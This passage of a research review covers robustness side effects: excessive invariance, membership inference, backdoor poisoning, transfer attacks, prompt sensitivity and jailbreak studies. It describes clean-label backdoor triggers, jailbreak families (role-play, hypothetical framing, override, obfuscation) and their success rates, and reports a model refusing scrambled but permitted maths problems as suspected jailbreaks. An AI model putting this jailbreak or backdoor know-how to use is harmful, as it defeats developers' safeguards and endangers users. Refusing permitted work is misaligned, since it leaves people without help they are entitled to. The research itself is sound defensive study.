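Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each test digit, their attack found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit within the budget. Forty people labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 digits. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand within the same budget, this level of agreement on a new label was reached for 88% of the digits.

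The next table shows how often classifiers gave the new label when the human label had changed. The second column is for an attack that limits how many pixels change. Its successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

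The ℓ∞ percentages are based on few images, and the ordinary network also failed on most of the digits changed by 0.3. Hardening therefore worsened an existing weakness. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than the ordinary network.

A mathematical proof of robustness does not rule out this weakness. One defence provably keeps 87% accuracy on the test set under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave the altered digit only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as the right answer even when the change has turned the digit into a different one.

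Such a network can still do well on ordinary test images, and Tramèr and colleagues use a toy dataset to explain how. Suppose the true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label outside the dataset, but in the tidied-up dataset its sign matches the label 99% of the time. A change of 0.99 can't flip x₂, but a change of just over 0.5 flips x₁ and therefore the true label. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has 99% robust accuracy on the dataset at a budget of 0.99, even though it ignores x₁, which determines the label. x₂ is the reverse of a non-robust feature because it is more robust than the label it predicts. MNIST probably has such features because its digits are centred and straightened. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST.

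Randomly rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the ordinarily trained network.

It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, some defences aim to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 32/255, which can turn one class into another. Tramèr and colleagues report no comparable test at the usual 8/255.

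### What a robust network reveals about its training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a network's training data. If a hospital trained a network on its patients' scans, confirming that someone's scan was in the training data reveals that they were a patient there. The simplest method is to check how confident the network is in the right label, since networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on.

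*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) gives two reasons why adversarial training should make it easier to tell whether an image was in the training set. First, it makes the network much more robust on training images than on test images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, withstands attacks on 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images. Second, it forces the network to give the same answer throughout a region around each training image, so each image has more influence on the trained network.

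They ran the attack on equal numbers of training and other images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The advantage is the improvement over guessing, doubled so that a perfect attack scores 1:

$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times (\text{inference accuracy} - 0.5)$$

These are the best inference accuracies they obtained against ordinary networks and against networks trained with projected gradient descent:

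| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Growth in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (38 people) | 55.9% | 68.8% | 3.2 times |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 2.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 3.5 times |

To infer whether an image was in the training set, the most successful attack on the hardened networks makes an adversarial example from the image and checks how confident the network still is. On CIFAR-10, a simpler rule would do nearly as well. Guessing "training image" whenever the network withstands the adversarial example would be right 74.7% of the time, because the network does so for 96% of training images but only 47% of other images.

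The leak depends on how a network becomes robust as well as how robust it is. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, produced a CIFAR-10 network with practically the same robust accuracy on test images (46.5%). But this network withstood attacks on only 76% of its training images, and the best inference accuracy was 67.1%, still well above the ordinary network's. All six defences in the study increased the leak, including three with proofs of robustness. The largest increase in advantage was 4.5 times, on the face images.

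These figures assume an attacker who knows the training budget and has found the best confidence threshold, so they somewhat overstate what a typical attacker could achieve. But they could understate the danger to particular people. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, point out that an average over all records hides the ones an attacker can identify with high confidence.

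### Planted backdoors

In a backdoor attack, someone slips altered examples into the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever it sees a particular trigger. The network otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. Adversarial training might be expected to help, since it teaches a network to ignore small changes.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite. They put a small patch in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels correct. Because nothing is mislabelled, such poisoning is hard to spot, but it is also usually weak. They then trained networks with and without attacks and counted how often the patch made a test image come out as the target class:

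| Dataset | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Backdoor success, ordinary | Robust accuracy, adversarial | Backdoor success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 17.2% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 64.1% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The attacker also needs less access to the training data when the network has been hardened. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the backdoor worked 15.2% of the time on the ordinary network and 88.9% of the time on the hardened one.

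Weng and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability to backdoor triggers after adversarial training to the features the network learns. Adversarial training pushes a network away from fragile patterns, and a trigger is a sturdy pattern that predicts the target class almost perfectly. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to eight brightness steps can't erase a bright patch, so the patch stays reliable during training while fainter patterns become unreliable. They also found that a trigger that only removes the blue from a small area works better after adversarial training, although they regard it as non-robust. This trigger may still fit their explanation, since setting a colour value to zero usually changes it by far more than eight steps.

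On this explanation, the word "trade-off" is too broad. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* similarly objected that the real finding is that robust networks use different features and so more readily pick up triggers that fit the class. Training against changes that do disturb the trigger should then help, and *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that training on spatial attacks gives notable robustness to the usual patch triggers. The journal version adds that training with common perturbations works only against certain trigger patterns. The network's design matters too. When Weng and colleagues added layers that remove noise from the network's internal activity, their adversarially trained MNIST network had 90.6% robust accuracy and a backdoor success rate of 20.8%, not far above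 the ordinary network's 17.2%.

Hardening can make a backdoor easier to remove. One defence estimates what the trigger looks like, then trains the network further on images that carry it with various labels, until the network stops associating the trigger with any particular label. Against a complicated trigger on CIFAR-10, this reduced backdoor success from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardening, because the ordinary network had learned from mislabelled images and the hardened one from correctly labelled ones.

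### Looking for a common cause

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", propose that overfitting and memorisation cause most of these side effects. Overfitting is the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record, and they measure it by how much likelier the network is to get that record right if it was in the training data:

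$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{record included}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{record left out})$$

A defence that raises either quantity should help any attack that exploits it. This fits the privacy result very well, since the gap between training and test images reveals which images are members. Increased membership inference also has the best support of the side effects described so far, because the effect has the same direction for six defences on three datasets and a mechanism predicts it.

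Excessive invariance fits this explanation less well. A feature like x₂ works as well on test images as on training images, so there is no gap between training and test performance to measure. Duddu and colleagues also count reliance on spurious attributes, whose link to the label breaks when the data change, as a kind of memorisation. That would cover both x₂ and a backdoor trigger, but it makes the idea too broad to predict which defences will create other weaknesses.

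Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) write that adversarial training can also increase unfairness, meaning systematically different results for different groups of people. They present *AMULET*, a software library for testing how defences affect other risks, and say that there is still no comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind such interactions.

### Weak spots that robust classifiers share

If robust networks all come to rely on the same features, their remaining errors may coincide as well. An attacker could then build an attack on a public robust network and use it on a private one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested this on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers of different designs. They used plain projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, on 500 images that every classifier got right beforehand.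 The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with direct attacks on the diagonal:

| Attack built on | ResNet-50 (2020) | ViT-B (2022) | Swin-B (2022) | ConvNeXt-B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 42.0% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 13.6% | 32.4% | 2.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 14.2% |

They also mapped each classifier's sensitivity to see whether the classifiers share weak spots. For every pixel value, the map shows whether raising it would increase the loss, decrease it or barely change it. Maps from two ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common. Maps from robust classifiers overlapped consistently, with the sensitive areas concentrated on the object in the picture, as the features account would predict.

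The overlap is real, but its effect on classifiers is modest. A simple attack transferred between robust classifiers 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% between ordinary ones. A method designed to transfer succeeded 5.9% of the time between robust classifiers and 14.3% between ordinary ones. Hardening therefore didn't make classifiers easier to attack from outside overall, but it did change which stand-in model an attacker should use. Attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, while those built on the other robust classifiers fooled it about 7% of the time.

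*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, with attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeding against an adversarially trained network about 40% to 50% of the time. Its attack budget is 16/255, four times as large, and its success rate includes errors the network would have made without an attack. Those errors probably account for most of the 40%. One attack that fooled an ordinary vision transformer only 7.5% of the time scored 39.7% against the adversarially trained network, and Croce and Hein's adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 37% of unaltered ImageNet pictures.

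Newer training methods have reduced the problem for classifiers but have not removed it. Transferred attacks succeeded against ConvNeXt-B, the most recent of the four, at most 2.2% of the time, but it is also hard to attack directly. Transferred attacks were 10% to 15% as successful as direct ones against it, similar to the 11% to 17% for Swin-B. Attacks built on ConvNeXt-B also worked on the older classifiers about as well as any other attacks did. The test included only one recent classifier, so this is thin evidence of a trend.

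The overlap was much greater between image encoders, the components that turn a picture into something a language model can use. Wang, Zheng and colleagues put three robust encoders, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, into the same question-answering system. Direct attacks on an encoder succeeded 13% to 14% of the time, and attacks transferred from another encoder succeeded 6% to 12% of the time. Attacks transferred between the 2024 and 2026 encoders succeeded almost as often as direct ones. All three encoders are hardened versions of one model, CLIP, so their common origin may explain part of the overlap.

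Purifiers, which clean up an image before an ordinary classifier sees it, did worst. They might, for example, blur the image, or add noise and remove it again with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Eight purifiers cut the success of an ordinary attack to 16% on average, but an attack built through a ninth, a simple diffusion purifier, succeeded 79% of the time. Two purifiers from 2025 failed against it 70% and 91% of the time. The attacker knew the classifier behind the purifiers, which made the task easier, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Attacks built through a simple blur fooled four of the five diffusion purifiers only 7% to 13% of the time. Some defences switch between purifiers at random so that an attacker can't know which one is in use, but this adds little protection if one attack gets through most of them.

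## Whether language models sensitive to wording are fragile in other ways

A language model may answer a question correctly, then get it wrong when someone rewords it or adds a few typos. Models tend to be consistent on tasks they do well, but a model that is sensitive to one kind of change is often steady under another. This evidence supports a narrower link than the proxy claim, under which the models most sensitive to wording should also struggle with unfamiliar subjects and irrelevant details, even when nobody is trying to get forbidden output from them.

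There are reasons to expect language models that are sensitive to wording to be fragile in other ways. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) asks whether a model responds to the meaning of a prompt or merely to the sequence of words. A model that responds only to the words could go wrong in many situations. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe shortcuts such as treating "no" or "never" as a sign that one sentence contradicts another. That pattern may be missing from unfamiliar data, an attacker can exploit it, and a paraphrase may remove it by accident, so one shortcut could cause all three failures. But Kumar and Mishra also call robustness "not a monolithic property" and warn that improving one part of it may harm another.

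### How much wording matters

A prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, scored 9.4% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best. The 70B model did better on average than the 7B version, but its scores varied slightly more between prompts. In a larger study of 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

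Some of this sensitivity comes from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Rigid answer matching marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly, so a prompt that changes only the style of the answer seems to change the model's ability. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less between prompts. Hauser and colleagues similarly found that many of BERT's apparent failures under word-substitution attacks came from flaws in the test.

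### An early test on unfamiliar data

In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested whether defences against attacks also help with unfamiliar data, and whether methods for handling unfamiliar data also help against attacks. They tested LLaMA2-7b, LLaMA2-13b and Mixtral-8x7b on four benchmarks. Two of these, PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++, contain text that attackers have altered with misspellings, synonyms and other changes. The other two contain text that they assumed was unlike the models' training data. One has 300 product reviews from the online shop Flipkart, and the other has 100 medical cases from DDXPlus.

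Neither defence changes the model's parameters. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), designed for attacks, has the model look for suspicious noise in the input, clean it up and check its own answer. In-context rewriting, designed for unfamiliar data, has the model rewrite the input to resemble a few examples. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Benchmark | No defence | AHP | Rewriting |
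|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13b | PromptRobust | 77.4% | 58.3% | 80.9% |
| LLaMA2-13b | Flipkart | 75.7% | 80.5% | 75.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | PromptRobust | 80.2% | 85.5% | 69.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | Flipkart | 80.7% | 84.7% | 85.0% |

For each model, Yang and colleagues rescaled the accuracies on each benchmark so that the worst strategy scored 0 and the best 1, then fitted a line through the pairs of adversarial and unfamiliar-data scores. The slope, which they call the correlation, was neutral for LLaMA2-7b, negative for LLaMA2-13b and positive for Mixtral.

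These slopes are very weak evidence. Each rests on three or four strategies per benchmark, and the rescaling gives Mixtral's four-point range on Flipkart the same weight as its 16-point range on PromptRobust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the negative slope depends heavily on AHP's bad result on PromptRobust. They also report 60% accuracy but 16% recall for LLaMA2-7b with rewriting on DDXPlus, although the two figures are equal everywhere else in that table. The 60% is probably a misprint, and if it was also used in the calculation, the neutral slope could be wrong.

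The slopes also compare defences within one model, whereas the proxy claim is mainly about differences between models. Without any defence, Mixtral did best and LLaMA2-7b worst on PromptRobust and on both sets of unfamiliar data. On AdvGLUE++, Mixtral and LLaMA2-13b were about equal, with LLaMA2-7b behind. So the models that did better under attack generally also did better on unfamiliar data. But this comparison covers only three models, all from 2023 and far weaker than current ones. The tables also give no accuracy on unaltered text, so greater general ability could explain the ranking. Effective robustness was designed to solve this problem for image classifiers.

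### Consistency on tasks that models have mastered

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's sensitivity to wording depends mainly on how well it can do the task. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered 100 questions from each of six datasets. The tasks ranged from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

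Each question came in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The noise was either absent, a replacement of the spaces with another character such as a tab, or a random string at the beginning and end. Output consistency is the share of questions for which all 24 answers agree:

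$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of questions } i \text{ with } a_{i,1} = a_{i,2} = \dots = a_{i,24}}{n}$$

Here aᵢ,ₖ is the model's answer to question i in configuration k, and n is the number of questions (100 for each dataset). One different answer makes a question inconsistent, while a question that gets the same wrong answer 24 times counts as consistent.

Task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in output consistency. On IMDB, for example, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and 81% to 94% consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model that lacks robustness in one setting is not necessarily brittle overall. This fits an earlier experiment on small models, *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), which found that fine-tuning on one wording of the film-review task removed the accuracy gap between wordings.

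However, accuracy and consistency are partly linked by definition, because if two answers to the same question differ, at least one is wrong. Each model gives 2,400 answers per dataset, so a model with 99.5% accuracy gives 12 wrong answers. These can make at most 12 of the 100 questions inconsistent, so the model must be at least 88% consistent. At 97% accuracy the guaranteed minimum is only 28%, and below about 96% there is none. On harder tasks, guessing creates a looser link because it makes a model both less accurate and less consistent.

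Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline, which assumes that a model answers each configuration of each question correctly with probability p, its average success rate, independently of the others. The chance of answering a question correctly in all 24 configurations is then p²⁴, or about 48% when p is 97% and 0.5% when p is 80%. Real models were more consistent than the baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

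This shows that the errors aren't random, but the baseline treats all questions as equally hard. Almost any model that is more accurate on some questions than others will therefore beat it. Suppose a model always gets the same 80 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 20. Its consistency is 100%, against a baseline of 0.5%, even though it gets a fifth of the questions wrong.

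The 92.4% also combines differences between datasets with differences between models. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, so much of the correlation must come from models answering easy tasks more consistently than hard ones. For the proxy claim, it matters more whether some models are more consistent than others of equal ability. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a clear case of this in two open-weight models from OpenAI. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. The larger model was also much more consistent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it was only six points more accurate. Robustness therefore seems to depend partly on the model as well as the task.

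Measurements inside models also suggest this, though they don't predict errors well. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) measured how strongly altered prompts disturb each layer of a model. In both models it compared, the pattern across layers was nearly the same for all three tasks. But on maths problems with typos, Llama-3-8B's last layer was disturbed at least four times as much as Phi-3.5's, and Llama-3-8B still kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5.

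A model can also look robust because it nearly always fails. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where performance and robustness had a correlation of 0.91 across datasets. But on one dataset, FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness, 63%. ToRR measures robustness by how little the score on each question varies, and the scores of a model that nearly always fails can't vary much.

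The conclusion about global brittleness therefore holds in a limited sense. A model that is inconsistent on GPQA can still be very consistent on IMDB. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also left out closed models because of the cost, and they say their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks, changes of meaning or tool use. They changed only how questions from well-known datasets were presented, so the results don't show how the models would do on unfamiliar data.

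They expect robustness to improve as models master more tasks, and suggest that researchers could pay it less attention. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. This is only indirect evidence about robustness to rewording, which makes up a ninth of their overall reliability score. Their most urgent concerns are whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task and whether it can predict its own failures.

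### Different changes, different weaknesses

If sensitivity to wording were a single trait, a model that handles one kind of change badly should handle others badly too. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested this on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded. They first separate sensitivity to wording from the difficulty of the questions. Let Y be 1 if the model gets question i right in version v, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

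$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_v[Y]\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_v(Y)\big]$$

The first term is large when the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large when its success on the same question depends on the version. For example, two models can both have 80% accuracy and a total variance of 0.16. One always gets the same 80% of questions right, so all of its variance is in the first term. The other gets every question right in 80% of versions, so all of its variance is in the second.

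The random baseline of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describes the second model. Romanou and colleagues found that the second term accounts for at most about half of a real model's variance. Wording alone may account for less, because they ran each version only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness in the answers.

The next table shows how many points of accuracy models lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding adds characters such as spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

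| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-8b | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70b | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt all the models about equally, but the models' rankings differ considerably across the other columns. GPT-5 lost the least from padding and the most from paraphrasing, while Llama 3.1 8b lost 21.6 points from padding and nothing from paraphrasing. GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning. The paraphrase results may be too favourable in general, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and its standardised language may be easier for models than a person's.

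Ashury-Tahan and colleagues concluded that different perturbations act like interchangeable noise. But their statistical tests pooled all nine models, so a change that harms one model's performance but not another's could appear to have little effect. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also found no uniform ranking of model families by robustness.

### Reasoning problems with distractions or new numbers

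Changing the numbers in a maths problem changes the right answer, so it tests whether a model can apply the same method to new numbers. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models often made arithmetic errors or reasoned invalidly on such variants. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) changed names and numbers in grade-school problems and found that writing a program was the least robust way for a model to solve them. This is probably because the computer runs the program even if the model has misunderstood the problem, whereas a model reasoning in words may still recover.

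Adding irrelevant text to a question doesn't change the correct answer, but it can distract a model. Rajeev and colleagues' remark about cats is one example, and text that resembles the question can be even more distracting. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that the more similar a distractor was to the question, the longer the model reasoned and the less accurate it became. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the models were probably mistaking similar text for useful information.

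Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, compared several kinds of change on the same 100 grade-school maths problems, at up to five levels of severity. The scores below are accuracies that give more weight to tests in which more of the text changed, except in the first row, which gives plain accuracy:

| Change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
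|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Longer, non-essential context | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The two strongest models handled everything except conflicting instructions, which fits the idea that mastering a task makes a model robust. Of the two weaker models, gpt-4o-mini lost about 21 points from irrelevant sentences but only four from typos, while phi4-mini lost 25 points from typos and none from irrelevant sentences.

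Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, the three stronger models recognised this only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. phi4-mini, the least accurate model and the most sensitive to typos, recognised it 47% of the time. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have encouraged the models to calculate one. Even so, anyone who ranked these models by their tolerance of typos would have wrongly predicted which was best at recognising an impossible premise.

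Newer models can withstand much stranger changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, in 13 ways that a person could undo with pen and paper, such as reversing words, writing the text in zigzags across a grid, or interleaving it with an irrelevant second problem. They nearly always told the model how to recover the original. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%.

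Part of the loss may come from having to decode the text, which is a separate skill, and from a limit on answer length, since Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong. In a second experiment that required no decoding, they gave models several unrelated, unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the closed ones held up better.

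Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on the rewritten problems, almost the same as Nemotron-7B, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as a jailbreak. Claude's refusals are therefore little evidence of whether it could have solved the problems, whereas Nemotron-7B's failures suggest that it has trouble with unusual text.

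## Jailbreaks and the weaknesses language models share

A jailbreak gets around a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak found on one model is a warning about others if the weakness comes from something most models have in common, such as the text they learn from. In that case, testing one model reveals a lot about the rest. If each model has its own weak points, they all have to be tested separately.

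*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes jailbreaks to a conflict between helpfulness and safety, and to safety training that fails to generalise. Both could affect any model that has gone through the usual training, which is a reason to expect shared weaknesses. But two such models might still fail on different prompts.

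### Training the same model again

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this with 150 small models of one billion parameters each. They started with 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with its own filtering and mixing. For each recipe, they took three base models, which had learned from the text but had not yet learned to refuse anything. These came from separate pretraining runs with different random seeds, which set a network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. They then made two models from each of the 75 base models, using the same further training, including safety training, and changing only the order of the examples.

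Two models derived from the same base model share a pretraining run. Comparing them with less closely related pairs separates the effect of that run from the effect of the data.

Every model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times. Each prompt combined a harmful request with a jailbreak, and a classifier judged whether the model had refused. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the non-refusal rates across the prompts. A high correlation means that the same prompts tend to work on both models, even if one refuses less often overall.

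Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. If a model complies half the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore divide the measured correlation r by a term for the reliability of each model's rates:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

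Here h is the correlation between the rates from a model's odd-numbered answers and those from its even-numbered answers. The second formula adjusts for the full set having twice as many answers as each half. Suppose h is 0.9 for both models. Then ρ is about 0.95, and a measured correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81. The averages after correction were:

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
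|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and the gap between twins and models from separate runs was slightly larger. Replacing the safety data with other public safety data hardly changed the gap.

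The seed mattered little. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the starting parameters and data order were identical. The runs differed only because of hardware and software, including tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation. Yet models from these repeated runs correlated at only 0.844, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the one for twins. Some of a model's weak points therefore depend on small variations in training that its developers can't easily reproduce.

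### Common failures and individual weak points

These results support the view that jailbreaks exploit both general weaknesses and weaknesses specific to each model. A rough way to combine the correlations is to treat each model's non-refusal rates as the sum of independent parts, with the same total variance in every model. The correlation between two models is then the share of that variance they have in common. By this estimate, about 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all the models, 3% comes from the data recipe, 17% from the particular pretraining run and under 2% from the order of the later training.

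The models' weaknesses overlap a lot partly because the models have the same design and safety training, so unrelated models may overlap less. They also overlap because some attacks are stronger than others and some requests are easier to refuse. To measure this second effect, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates (reusable wording placed around a request). They estimated the average effect of each template and each request and subtracted both. The gap between twins and other models with the same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from different runs therefore agree mostly on which templates are strong and which requests are hard to refuse, and much less on which unexpected combinations get through.

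An attacker could still rely on the strongest prompts to work on other models. When given the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, a model trained on the same data in a separate run complied about 93% as often as the first, and a model trained on different data complied about 92% as often.

Ranking the attacks is less reliable. The best of the 91 templates on one model was also the best on its twin in 67% of pairs. On a model from a different run of the same data, this fell to 27%, still far above the 1% expected by chance. Templates with similar success rates can easily swap places, especially since each rate was measured on only 5 to 24 prompts. But even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on a model from another run 25.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% on a twin. For leads of more than 20 points, the figures were 8.9% and 0.05%.

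A model's overall failure rate depends much more on its data. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models in their average failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the later training for 19%. These shares are uncertain because there were only 25 recipes, and the 95% interval for the data recipe is 12% to 70%. Testing one model is still an unreliable way to judge its recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe.

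A model's weak points are distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Using 50 random prompts, Chang and colleagues matched a model to another from the same run, among 75 candidates, 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run was much harder. Even with nearly all the prompts, they succeeded for 24 of 50 models, compared with the two expected from guessing.

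A strong jailbreak found in testing is useful evidence about similar models, but a tester who fixes only the worst few prompts on one model may miss the worst ones on the next. The evidence comes from models far smaller than current commercial ones, and nobody has repeated the experiment at commercial scale. The classifier also missed many refusals, so its average non-refusal rate of 52.8% fell to 27.8% after correction against human labels. These errors probably don't explain the main result, because the gap between twins and other models also appeared in 1,200 answers that two of the researchers labelled by hand. The gap was 0.156 with the hand labels and 0.203 with the classifier.

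### Attack families and the measure of success

Niloy and Rahaman compared unrelated models. They tested seven open-weight models with 50 prompts from each of five attack families. A direct request makes no attempt at disguise. Role-play asks the model to take on a character, hypothetical framing presents the request as fiction or speculation, and an override claims to cancel the model's safety rules. Obfuscation hides the request in a code, an unusual spelling or another language. Another language model judged the answers, and the table shows how often it found at least some harmful content:

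| Model | Direct request | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 62% | 94% | 36% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 2% | 82% | 6% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 6% | 66% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 14% | 56% | 4% | 56% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 6% | 32% | 0% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 6% | 26% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 2% | 18% | 2% | 64% |

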